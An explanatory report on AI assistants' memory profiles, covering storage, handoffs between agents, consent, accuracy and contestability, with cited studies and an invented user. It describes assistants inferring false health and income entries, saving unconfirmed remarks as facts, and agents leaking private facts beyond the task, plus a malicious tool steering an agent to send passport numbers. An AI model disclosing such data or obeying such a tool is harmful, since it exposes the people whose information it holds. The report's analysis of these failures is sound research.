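# Passing user profiles between AI agents and sessions: consent, accuracy and the right to contest

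## What a user profile is and how it passes between AI agents

A *user profile* is the stored text or data that an AI system uses to represent a particular person. The main AI assistants, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, offer such profiles under the name "memory". A profile can hold a person's name, job, hobbies and location, the details that the news site The Decoder lists for Gemini. It can also hold guesses about their health, money or mood. Each statement in a profile, such as "user is vegetarian", is an *entry*. A *stated entry* repeats something the person said about themselves, while an *inferred entry* is a conclusion the system drew from what the person said or did. An entry's *source record* is the conversation, file or action it came from. *Provenance* is the information that links an entry to its source record, to a date and to the system that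 wrote it.

A *handoff* is the passing of all or part of a profile to a later session, another agent, a tool or another provider, called the *recipient*. (An agent is an AI system that carries out the steps of a task, such as searching, filling in forms or making a booking, as well as answering questions.) The recipient often has no information about the person beyond what the handoff contains. A *derived entry* is any entry, summary or decision that a system produces from an earlier entry, and a mistake in the original can persist in it.

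### How assistants store and reuse notes

Chatting with an assistant almost never changes the underlying language model. Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, written for the law firm ZwillGen, that the model's billions of parameters do not change after training. The application around the model keeps notes and puts them back into the context window, the text the model reads before answering. Even within one conversation, the application typically sends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, with each new one.

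A survey of agent memory by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), *From Storage to Experience*, puts the arrangement into a formula. The agent's action at step $t$ follows

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M, o_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's fixed parameters, $I$ for its standing instructions and $o_t$ for what it has just received, such as a new message. $M$ is the whole external store of notes, and $m_t$ is the part that the application fetches for this step. A user profile is stored in $M$. Errors can therefore occur because the store contains a false entry or because the application fetches a true but irrelevant one. Because $M$ is outside the model, a company can usually look up, change or delete an entry without retraining the model. Loomba and Leong compare such storage to a conventional database of personal information.

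"Memory" can refer to several kinds of store, and it matters to the user which one a product has. A chat history is a word-for-word record of conversations and the source for most profile entries.

A list of saved facts stores short items separately from the chats. If a user asks ChatGPT to remember a July trip to Singapore, for example, the application writes a line recording the trip. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting the original chat does not automatically delete that line.

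With a synthesized summary, a background process goes through many conversations and writes a running description of the user. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming". OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives an example in which the process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. These updates keep the summary from going stale, as saved lists do. But the summary also includes details that the user never asked anyone to keep, and one sentence may draw on a dozen chats, so its sources are harder to trace. The user also sees only a high-level view on ChatGPT's summary page, which OpenAI says may leave details out.

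An application can also leave the chat history unchanged and search it, fetching passages when a question requires them. Claude does this on paid plans and shows each search in the conversation. The software developer Simon Willison, who examined the feature in September 2025, welcomed that visibility and contrasted it with the "dossier" that ChatGPT compiles. A fetched passage keeps its original wording, so a misreading of it affects only one answer unless the application saves the result.

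Most products mix these stores. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

### Three routes of a handoff

User profiles most often pass from one session to the next within the same assistant. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash metering. ChatGPT uses the profile to name the photographer's own camera, housing and flash units and recommend a trigger that works with them. Without the profile, it gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check compatibility.

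An assistant can also pass a profile to another agent or a tool during a task. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a single store for the Claude chat assistant and for Cowork, an agent that carries out longer pieces of work. A user who asks Cowork to draft an update for a manager doesn't need to explain who the manager is or how she likes her updates, because Cowork already has those details from the user's chats. Chat can likewise use what comes up in Cowork. Many other handoffs send information outside the company. On some phones, Gemini can call a restaurant to book a table, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that the user must first review and approve the details Gemini plans to share, such as a name and phone number. Some handoffs are easier to miss, as ChatGPT may include a user's location or dietary preference in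 a web search.

The third route runs from one provider to another. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced Google's version, in which the user asks the old assistant to summarize their preferences, relationships and personal context, then pastes the summary into Gemini. The user can also upload the complete chat history from the old service. A pasted summary omits most of the source records behind its entries, so Gemini inherits whatever the old assistant got wrong. An uploaded history includes those records, so Gemini can draw its own conclusions from them, though it can also make its own mistakes.

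Agents and tools from different makers need a common format to exchange user data. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an AI application to outside tools and data. For example, a calendar service publishes a list of the actions it offers and the inputs each one needs. The application sends a request with those inputs filled in, and the service returns a result. *AI Agents and Memory*, from the think tank New America, likens the protocol to a USB-C plug and gives the example of an agent that books a doctor's appointment. The agent gets the user's preference for morning slots from the calendar and their insurance details from a health app, so it doesn't have to ask the user for either.

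In agent-to-agent protocols, such as A2A, which Google introduced in 2025, one agent publishes a description of what it can do. Another agent sends it a task as text, files or structured data, and gets back progress reports and a finished result.

Both kinds of protocol define the form of the exchange, but the sender decides the content. A request for "low-sugar dinners for a diabetic" is a valid message whether or not the user has diabetes. Using a common protocol also does not guarantee that the system at the other end is trustworthy. Google, for example, warns that it does not control, monitor or secure the custom MCP servers that users connect to Gemini.

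### From saved memories to background synthesis

OpenAI began testing saved memories with a small group on 13 February 2024 and dates the launch to April of that year. The feature had reached free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users by 5 September 2024, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). ChatGPT saved these memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something.

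In 2025 the companies began to use more of each user's chat history. On 10 April ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, and OpenAI introduced the first version of dreaming, a background process that turns those conversations into memories. A lighter version of the chat-history feature began rolling out to free users on 3 June. On 13 August Google switched on Gemini's use of past chats by default in the first countries to get the feature, 9to5Google (2025) reported.

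Import tools and a more capable form of background synthesis followed in 2026. On 26 February Google began extending Gemini's use of past chats to free users worldwide, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026). In March Anthropic opened Claude's memory to free users and released an import tool at the same time. 9to5Mac's *Free Claude users can now use memory and import context from rivals* interpreted this as a bid for customers of competing chatbots. Google released its own import tools on 26 March, though not at first in Europe, and was still promoting them on 19 November in its *ICYMI* (2026).

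OpenAI released the new version of dreaming on 4 June, the same day Bonifacic (2026) reported on it in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. OpenAI had cut the computing needed to serve it to free users to about a fifth. Anthropic has since taken the opposite approach with Claude, which used to rebuild one summary every 24 hours. For most users, Claude now saves separate topics during the chat, and they can open, edit or delete each one.

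The defaults now differ mainly in how they treat sensitive subjects. Claude's memory is on by default for Free, Pro and Max plans and off for Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The memory leaves out health, race, religion, politics and similar topics unless the user opts in, and it never stores government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status.

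Gemini's memory is also on by default in Britain, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, and The Decoder reported the same for Europe. While it is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from the user's chats to personalise answers. Google's privacy notice gives consent as the legal basis for Memory under EU and UK law, which is in tension with having it on by default.

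When ChatGPT's memory began drawing on chat history in 2025, OpenAI exempted people who had already opted out of memory. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unprompted. According to its current help page, sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it, and checking for it is left to them. The blogger Vonk (2026) went through the help pages of five assistants in September for *Which AI assistant?* and reported that two smaller rivals, Grok and Perplexity, also offer memory on their free plans.

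So a person who never opens the settings of Claude or Gemini is likely to have a profile, and may never have read it.

### Consent, accuracy and contestability

Three standards apply to any handoff, and a handoff can meet any two of them but fail the third. *Consent* is a person's informed, revocable agreement to a particular use or handoff of information about them. *Accuracy* is the degree to which an entry is true, current and no more certain than its source record warrants. *Contestability* is a person's ability to challenge an entry or its use and get a reasoned answer from someone who can change it.

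New America describes a case where consent is missing. A user asks an assistant to find a physical therapist. Later, while the user is applying for disability accommodations, the agent brings up that request unprompted to recommend insurance coverage. The record of the request may be accurate, and the user may be able to correct it, but nobody asked whether it could be used to recommend insurance.

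In the bakery example from Loomba and Leong's article, a user with a gluten allergy asks where to take a friend who loves sponge cake, and the memory system concludes that the user is no longer allergic. Suppose this user has agreed to share food needs with a restaurant-booking agent, and the companies behind the memory system and the agent both answer complaints and correct mistakes quickly. Even with consent and a working way to contest errors, the inaccurate profile leads the agent to book a table where the user cannot safely eat.

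Contestability can also fail when consent and accuracy hold. A tenant might let an assistant send the true entry "works freelance" to a letting agency, whose software then ranks the application last. If no one at the agency will explain or review the ranking, the tenant cannot dispute how the agency used the entry, even though they agreed to share it and it is correct. Going back to the assistant would not help much. Google states, for example, that third-party apps handle the data they receive from Gemini under their own policies, and that deleting the data in Gemini does not delete their copies.

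The standards for consent, accuracy and the right to contest depend on one another. Someone who agrees to share "my food preferences" without seeing the entries has given only weak consent, and an error is hard to contest until someone discovers it. But a company that meets one standard does not automatically meet the others.

### An invented example: Ana

Ana is an invented user whose assistant has memory switched on by default. She asks it about diabetes medicine for her father and, in a separate chat, for cheap recipes. She does not have diabetes, and she says nothing about what she earns. The assistant's background process adds "user manages diabetes" and "user has a low income" to her profile.

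Both entries are inferred, but they have different faults. The first is false because it attributes her father's illness to Ana. The second might be true, but plenty of people on good salaries look for cheap recipes, so the entry is worded with far more certainty than the chat justifies. "User asked for cheap recipes" would have been accurate.

Some days later Ana wants a week of dinners planned, and the assistant passes her profile to a meal-planning agent. The agent returns a low-sugar, low-cost menu, which Ana finds a little dull but doesn't question. The profile then goes to an insurance-comparison agent, which receives the two entries but none of the chats. The meal planner left out dessert because of the entry "manages diabetes". In an insurance comparison, the same entry is an existing medical condition, and "has a low income" is a reason to list the cheapest cover first. Ana asked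 both agents for help, but nobody showed her the entries or asked whether either agent could have them.

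## Writing the profile: what assistants record and how often it is wrong

Ana's diabetes entry was already false when the assistant saved it, before either agent received it. After something triggers a new entry, a model extracts a statement from the conversation, and the application compares that statement with what it has already stored. Later conversations should then update or remove the entry.

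### What triggers an entry

Most published evidence on memory comes from test conversations, but *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied what ChatGPT had saved about real users. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and eighty regular ChatGPT users requested theirs and donated it to the researchers. They came from Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and most lived in Europe or the United States. ChatGPT saves memories through an internal tool called "bio", so the researchers searched the logs for each time the tool confirmed a change and traced it back to the user's preceding message. They found 2,050 entries in the accounts of 65 people, an average of about 32 each.

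To see who had started each entry, the researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a request, and ChatGPT started the other 96% on its own. The split is approximate because the search would miss requests worded differently. The search terms listed in the paper are also English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages. But a few missed requests would not change the finding that ChatGPT started most entries, and OpenAI's rules allowed it to save anything likely to be useful later. The conversations that produced entries contained 22,971 user messages, so about one message in eleven triggered an entry.

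The study covers the older saved-memory system. With dreaming, OpenAI's newer background process, often no single message triggers an entry. Some research systems also record information without a trigger. In the design described in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025), a model writes a short summary for long-term storage after every exchange, whether or not the user said anything worth keeping.

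### What the entries contain

At the extraction step, a model turns part of a conversation into a short statement. Westhäußer and colleagues start each profile as a form with empty categories, including name, age, interests, personality traits and tone. A model reads the current conversation and fills in what it can. A field for personality traits may lead the model to fill it in even when the user has only asked about train times.

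Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the ChatGPT entries by content. It found personal data as the GDPR defines it in 28% of them, most often names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity. It found special-category data, the GDPR's term for especially sensitive subjects such as health, religion and political opinions, in only 7% of entries, but 54% of participants had at least one entry with such data, and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not record sensitive information unless the user asked.

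The legal categories were hard to apply. On a sample of 100 entries, two of the researchers agreed 88% of the time, but the model's classifications matched theirs only 74% of the time on average. The 28% and 7% are therefore rough estimates.

The model also classified 52% of entries as psychological, meaning that they described what a person wanted, felt, believed or intended. This classification was more reliable, with 93% agreement between the model and the researchers. One entry recorded a fear of failure in career decisions, and another recorded that the user had been feeling lonely at times. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries and emotions in 14%. Goals usually last longer than moods, so the mix fits OpenAI's stated aim of keeping durable details. But an entry about loneliness can become inaccurate within a few months, and the person may never mention the subject again.

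### How closely the entries match the conversations

The figure from the study that is easiest to misread is 84%. The paper's summary presents it as the share of memories "directly grounded in user context". The underlying measure counts words:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{words in the entry that also appear in the user's history}}{\text{words in the entry}}$$

The average overlap was 84%, but a false entry can score well on this measure. Suppose Ana wrote, "My father manages his diabetes with tablets." The false entry "user manages diabetes" would score 67%, because two of its three words appear in her message. If she had typed "user" in another chat, the entry would score 100%.

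The "history" in this calculation also included ChatGPT's earlier entries about the person, so a new entry that repeated a mistake from an earlier one would match it word for word. Average overlap was 63% with only the user's own messages in the same conversation and 47% with the single message that triggered the entry.

Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each entry with the user's history and rate how well the history supported it on a five-point scale, which is a closer measure of accuracy. GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as directly stated by the user or as a paraphrase or summary of what the user said, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. The researchers checked 50 of these ratings by hand and agreed with about 94% of them.

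In one of their examples, a user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy during the day, and ChatGPT saved that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. The model classified this as a logical inference. Another user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The model classified this as weakly supported, since people also look up music for a friend or a party. The entry may well be true, but it is worded with more certainty than the request supports.

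Some of ChatGPT's entries were probably rated too low because the rating model could not see uploaded files. If a user attached a CV and asked for a cover letter, for example, an entry with the user's name could look invented. A high rating shows only that the conversation supports the entry, which can still be false if the user exaggerated or was playing a role.

### The odds for a 30-entry profile

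A 4% error rate sounds low, but a profile holds many entries. If each entry has a 4% chance of being unsupported and the errors are independent of one another, the chance that a profile of 30 entries contains at least one is

$$1-(1-0.04)^{30} = 1-0.294 \approx 0.71$$

or about 71%. The expected number of unsupported entries is $30 \times 0.04 = 1.2$. Thirty is a realistic size, close to the average in the ChatGPT study. If the true rate is 2%, because the rest of the 4% came from files the rating model could not see, the chance falls to about 45%. If weakly supported entries count as errors too, the rate is 9% and the chance rises to about 94%.

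In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. In the ChatGPT study, word overlap rose sharply when the researchers added earlier entries to the comparison, which they took as a sign that old entries may influence new ones. A false entry such as "manages diabetes" could lead to "prefers low-sugar food" and "is careful about weight". Some people also use an assistant in ways that make mistakes more likely, such as asking on behalf of relatives.

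When errors cluster in this way, the average is still 1.2 per profile, but fewer people have a faulty profile. Suppose the 30 entries came in six groups of five, and each group was either all right or all wrong. The chance of at least one error would then be $1-0.96^6$, or about 22%. An affected profile would contain between five and six errors on average, compared with fewer than two if errors were independent. The people affected would be harder to help, because the false entries would appear to confirm one another.

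### When the assistant's own remarks become entries

A study of donated data cannot easily count what a system failed to record, because real conversations come with no list of what it should have recorded. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used simulated users instead. The researchers gave 20 invented people life stories in which jobs, health and tastes change over the years, then generated long conversations between each person and an assistant. Because the life stories were fixed in advance, the researchers knew which entries a system should make. They tested memory software that developers can add to their own assistants, and used GPT-4o to grade the results.

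| Memory system | Expected facts recorded | Recorded entries judged accurate | Unconfirmed assistant remarks ignored | Updates made correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% |

The column on unconfirmed remarks covers false statements the assistant makes during the chat. In one example, the assistant says that a user's friends Linda and Mark supported her. The user thanks it and refers to her friends Linda and Joseph, but the memory system still saves Mark. MemOS recorded the most facts but also saved more than half of these false remarks. Memobase kept most of them out, but it recorded little overall.

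Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, so MemOS's lead calls for some caution. The reported weaknesses are more convincing because MemOS shares them. The accuracy figures are much worse than those for ChatGPT, partly because the products differ and partly because the test conversations deliberately include false remarks. Neither set of figures measures the error rate of an assistant on sale today.

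*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports a similar problem in two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When the agents stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded 86–100% of them as confirmed information or as facts about the user, depending on the agent and the underlying model. So if an agent suggests flying on Friday and the user changes the subject, the profile may say that the user is flying on Friday. When a proposal had limits, OpenJarvis kept them in only 4–11% of cases, so a suggestion for one trip could become a general preference.

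### Merging entries and replacing old ones

A new statement often concerns something already in the profile. The application can then add an entry, combine the new information with an existing entry or replace the old version. Combining can damage a correct entry. *MemTrace* (2026), which traces errors in memory systems to the operation that caused them, found that Mem0 had saved "User has opened their own car maintenance shop" and later rewritten it as an entry about opening a shop "which was a dream", omitting that the shop was for car maintenance. In another case, Mem0 changed the date of an artwork from August to October because it had attached "last week" to the wrong conversation.

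The most detailed independent test of this step is in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026), which looked at the notes an application gives the model before it answers. In the paper's example, a user is writing to a colleague, Alex Chen, about a daily meeting that has moved from 9:30 to 10:45. The application might fetch the old time, or the meeting time of a different Alex.

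To prevent the first mistake, a system can give each entry a *key*, a label for the thing it describes, such as "time of the meeting with Alex Chen". Each entry also has a period during which the application treats it as current. If the old entry $f$ began at time $a$ and a new entry $f'$ with the same key arrives at time $u$, the periods become

$$f: [a, u) \qquad\qquad f': [u, \infty)$$

The old time stays in the history, but the application no longer fetches it as current.

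Deng and Sinchaisri tested this on 1,200 requests about invented people and projects. With correct keys, no request brought up an outdated value. When the system ignored the keys, 70.3% of requests did, usually alongside the current value. The test exaggerates the problem, since the researchers made 80% of the facts change at least once. Reweighting the results to represent a store where 70% of facts never change narrowed the gap between the two systems but did not close it.

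The hard part is assigning the right key. "The standup" and "our morning call with Alex" may be the same meeting. If the system misses the connection, it keeps both times as current. In the test, missing 20% of such connections exposed outdated values in 37% of requests. If the system wrongly connects two different meetings, it removes a correct entry. When it made wrong connections at the same 20% rate, 22.5% of requests lost the current value. Wrong connections are harder for a user to notice than missed ones because nothing false appears in the profile.

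When the possible keys were known in advance, language models were good at connecting a change to the entry that had changed, but they occasionally made wrong connections and so did worse overall than a simple rule-based program. In more open conversations, which are closer to ordinary chats, the models had to work out the keys themselves and connected no more than 6.2% of changes to the right entry.

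Keys did not solve the problem of shared names. In 223 of the requests, the first name matched more than one person, and in 145 of these the application fetched a fact about the wrong one. Usually it also fetched the right fact and ranked it first. But a language model that receives both may use either, and the two models tested did include facts about the wrong person in their text.

### Why outdated entries survive

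Some entries expire on a known date. A note that a party is next Saturday is out of date on Sunday, and the application can update it using the date alone. Changes in someone's diet, job or health don't happen on a known date, so the application must detect them in a later conversation.

The systems in the HaluMem test often failed to update stored facts. Mem0 missed 74% of the required updates and MemOS missed 37%. Chen and colleagues blame the extraction step for much of this, because a system can't update a fact it never recorded. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, the agent Hermes still held the old value after a revision in 27–47% of cases.

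*STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which a later event implicitly makes an earlier memory invalid. Models could recognize that a memory was out of date and still fail to use the new information. They also tended to accept questions that assumed the old fact was still true. Changes that affected other facts were especially hard. For example, a user who mentions only a move to another city may also need a new gym and doctor and have a different commute.

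### OpenAI's tests of its own memory

OpenAI measures ChatGPT's memory against three goals: carrying useful context into new chats, following preferences and staying current. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives the scores from OpenAI's comparison of its 2024, 2025 and 2026 systems. Recall of facts rose from 41.5% with saved memories in 2024 to 67.9% with the first version of dreaming in 2025 and 82.8% with the current version. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

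These are large gains. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has returned home from Singapore asks for takeout that is still open. With a stale memory, ChatGPT recommends McDonald's delivery in Singapore, while the new system finds restaurants near the user's home. But the current version still fails about one in six tests of factual recall and one in four tests where the passage of time matters.

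The scores also rate only ChatGPT's answers, not the profile behind them. Deng and Sinchaisri point out that a correct answer can hide bad notes. If the notes contain both an old meeting time and the new one, the model may happen to pick the right one, but the recipient of a handoff could get both. OpenAI also describes no test for false entries. A profile that wrongly lists an illness would lose points only if a test question depended on it.

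Outside researchers cannot easily determine how much ChatGPT stores about a user by counting the entries on its memory summary page, because the page shows only part of what ChatGPT can draw on. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Replika, found that asking the assistants detailed questions revealed on average 21.2% more stored information than their visible memories did.

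### Keeping doubtful conclusions out of the profile

Many of these errors start when a system can only save a conclusion as fact or discard it, and researchers have tried adding a third option.

*Not Yet in the Profile* (Kim, Shah and Wang, 2026) presents UAPM, a system that divides its notes about a user into three parts. The Profile contains conclusions with enough support. The Buffer contains possible conclusions, the evidence for and against them, and what would settle them. The Rulebook contains guidance on how much evidence to require for that user. Only the Profile goes to the model that makes recommendations or answers questions.

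The researchers give the example of a fantasy fan who rates a fantasy drawing guide three stars out of five. The reader may be losing interest in fantasy, or may just not like drawing guides. UAPM can hold both explanations in the Buffer until the reader rates more books. Waiting is often worthwhile because many low ratings don't reflect a lasting change in taste. In the Amazon book data the researchers used, 64% of unusually low ratings for a favourite genre were followed by another four- or five-star rating for that genre within the reader's next ten ratings.

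UAPM's gains in tests were modest. Its book rating predictions were off by 0.580 stars on average, compared with 0.594 for the best competing method with a profile of the same size. In a film-tagging task, it chose the right tag 53.1% of the time, against 50.6%. The advantage was clearer just after an ambiguous event, when its average error on book ratings was 0.687 stars, against 0.734 for a version of UAPM without the Buffer and Rulebook.

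The same tests give a reason to be careful about updating profiles. On two of the three datasets, every method that wrote a profile only once beat every competing method that kept revising it. UAPM did better than both groups. Frequent revision seems to help only when the system is selective about what it accepts.

Kim and colleagues tested UAPM on ratings, tags and forum questions but did not run a user study, so its value for a personal assistant is still unknown. The Buffer can also grow into a second profile. In the book test, 78.5% of the possible conclusions had been neither accepted nor removed by the end. The researchers say the Buffer should follow the same rules on access and deletion as the Profile, because it holds unverified guesses about a person.

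BeliefMem, from Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, takes the opposite approach and shows the doubt to the model. It can store several conclusions about the same thing, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is. When new evidence of strength $\Delta$ supports a conclusion with score $p$, the score becomes

$$p_{\text{new}} = \min\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\bigr)$$

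If the evidence supports a competing conclusion instead, the score drops to 0.25. The cap of 0.99 means that no entry ever becomes certain.

On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, BeliefMem scored 42.4 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones. Mem0 scored 35.2 when the researchers ran it, but its developers had reported 41.0, which makes BeliefMem's lead much smaller. The researchers also planted false memories in a text-based game of household tasks, and BeliefMem corrected them at nearly twice the rate of a system that stored single conclusions. This result is more relevant to profiles, though the false memories were about the game, not a person.

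The scores can mislead. A language model supplies them, and Liao and colleagues state that they are not calibrated, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven out of ten such entries are true. New conclusions also start at 0.7 or higher. If Ana's entry "user has a low income" starts at 0.7, and each further request for cheap recipes is assumed to count as evidence of strength 0.5, the score rises to 0.85 after a second request and about 0.93 after a third. The formula treats the requests as separate pieces of evidence, even though all three may have the same cause unrelated to income, such as a liking for lentils.

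### How Ana's father disappeared from the entry

The assistant saved the diabetes entry without Ana asking it to. The error occurred during extraction, when the model recorded the illness but left out that it was her father's. "User asked about diabetes medicine for her father" would have been accurate, but her profile would then have included health information about a man who may never have used the assistant.

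Later chats could make the entry look better supported. If Ana asks what her father can eat at a birthday dinner, a system that matches on "diabetes" may count the question as further evidence. A correction is much less likely to come up, because people seldom mention illnesses they do not have.

UAPM and BeliefMem would probably help more with the income entry, where the evidence allows several explanations. The conversation behind the diabetes entry was clear, but the model misread it. If the model detects no uncertainty, nothing prompts UAPM to use the Buffer, and BeliefMem may store the false conclusion with a high score and no alternative. Both systems also wait for later behaviour to settle a question, whereas the assistant could have asked Ana whether the medicine was for her.

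## Asking for consent and choosing what to pass on

If the assistant had asked Ana whether the diabetes medicine was for her, the false entry would never have reached anyone. But the assistant could have kept the entry from both agents even without knowing it was false, because neither of them needed her whole profile. Before a handoff, someone has to decide who the recipient is, what it needs for the task, which entries meet that need, who approves them, how long the approval lasts and how the person can withdraw it. For Ana's two requests, careful answers might look like this:

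| Decision | Meal-planning agent | Insurance-comparison agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The agent, and any shop it asks for prices | The agent, and every insurer it asks for a quote |
| What the task needs | Foods to avoid, number of people, a budget if Ana sets one | The kind of cover, and answers to the insurers' own questions |
| Entries that meet the need | Neither "manages diabetes" nor "has a low income" | Neither; Ana answers any health questions herself |
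| Who approves | Ana, once, for her food preferences | Ana, after seeing the exact answers |
| For how long | Until the menu arrives | Until the quotes arrive |
| How approval ends | Ana cancels, and the agent gets nothing more | Ana cancels, but insurers may keep what they already have |

A user's profile often reaches several companies. According to *ToolMinimize* (2026), which presents a filter for the data that agents send to tools, a single request may trigger 5 to 20 tool calls, and each tool's operator has its own data policies. If the first agent delegates part of the work to a second, the user has agreed only to the first agent's practices. Ana's approval for the meal planner should therefore state whether the planner may pass anything on.

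The assistant also needs some way to tell a reputable recipient from an impostor. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), an organisation that promotes data portability, is extending its Trust Registry to AI services for this purpose. DTI's *AI & Data Portability* says that two services could vet each other before sharing sensitive data. DTI is still working out what the vetting should involve and which credentials should count. A registry could help Ana's assistant confirm that an insurance agent is genuine and has decent security, but it wouldn't help the assistant decide whether that agent needs to know about diabetes.

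Choosing what to pass on is a matter of *data minimisation*, the rule that organisations should collect, use and share only the personal information they need. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that companies often weaken this rule by defining their purposes broadly, for example as "improving services". An agent's use of data can be judged against a narrower purpose, the task the user has just authorised. But people rarely list the data a task requires. For example, "Find me cheap travel insurance" doesn't specify whether the request should include health information.

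Tools can also request more data than they need. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a malicious or buggy travel tool that instructs an agent to include passport numbers when it books domestic flights. ToolMinimize checks each tool call after the agent fills it in and before it is sent. This works best when the tool's description states the minimum data the tool needs. Otherwise, ToolMinimize relies on the fields marked as required in the description, so a tool that wrongly marks the passport number as required could still get it.

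Passing on what a user needs, without the condition behind it, is often the least revealing way to meet that need. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis. One blind participant asks for answers without extra asterisks, which interfere with a screen reader. Another has told ChatGPT about using a wheelchair but has never named the condition behind it. Similarly, a meal planner can write the same menu from "low-sugar dinners" as from "manages diabetes".

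### Contextual integrity

Under *contextual integrity*, a theory developed by Helen Nissenbaum, information should flow according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. Those norms depend on the kind of information, who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about and the *transmission principle*, which means the conditions under which it is passed on, such as "in confidence". A flow that breaks the norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret.

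When Ana asked about her father's medicine, she gave an assistant health information about him in order to help him. In the insurance handoff, the assistant sends health information that is supposedly about Ana to a business, for the purpose of choosing her cover. Only the type of information is the same. Contextual integrity therefore gives a reason to stop the handoff before anyone checks whether the entry is true.

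The same objection to the handoff would apply if Ana did have diabetes and wanted car insurance. But a travel or health insurer may well ask about existing conditions, and then the application should include a true answer, so a rule against ever sending health data to insurers would be too broad. The answer should still come from Ana, because an old guess in a profile is a poor basis for a declaration to an insurer.

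Memory makes such violations more likely because something said once, for one purpose, becomes available in every later conversation. One person Taheri and colleagues interviewed keeps a separate nutrition persona in Gemini. This person asked the ordinary Gemini chat where to have dinner with a friend, and it replied that the idea didn't fit their diet. Two participants said a remembered fact was acceptable when relevant, and one of them also wanted the assistant to explain why it was bringing the fact up.

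Participants also differed over who they thought was listening. Six found it easier to tell an assistant about a disability than to tell people, and they mostly had in mind the assistant itself, which doesn't judge. Three thought first of the company that stores the chats and disclosed less than they would to a person they trusted. So if a consent screen mentions only "your assistant", people may agree who would have refused the company.

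### How often agents disclose more than a task needs

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models follow such norms. The researchers invented 10 people with an average of 147 facts each and gave the models about 46 writing tasks per person, such as negotiating with a landlord or appealing a health insurer's decision. On average, a task required sharing about 7 of the facts and withholding about 84. GPT-5 decided which facts belonged in each group by playing three kinds of people, from very private to unconcerned about privacy. The researchers counted a fact only when all three agreed, so the test covers only fairly clear cases.

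Each model received the person's whole profile and wrote every message five times. The researchers measured how many of the needed facts each model included, and how many facts it revealed at least once to someone who should not have had them.

| Model | Needed facts included | Facts revealed at least once where they did not belong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 44% |
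| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 46% |
| Qwen3 32B | 58% | 69% |

The last column is a worst-case measure. It does not mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages leaked something. GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the facts it should have withheld on one task, 9.6% over 40 tasks, and 25.1% with five attempts at each of the 40. Small risks add up over many messages, just as small error rates do over the entries in a profile. If a fact has a 1% chance of leaking in each message, independently of the others, it has about a 33% chance of leaking at least once in 40 messages. This cumulative risk matters to a person who lets an assistant write to doctors, employers and landlords for a year.

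The insurance appeal is close to Ana's case. GPT-5 included 90% of the health facts that the appeal needed. In at least one of its five attempts, it also revealed 14% of the health facts and 11% of the mental health facts that it should have left out. Mireshghallah and colleagues call this a "granularity failure", because the model picks the right subject but fails to separate the necessary details from the rest. Other errors were harder to excuse, such as a message about a lease that disclosed to the landlord that the tenant's nursing licence was suspended.

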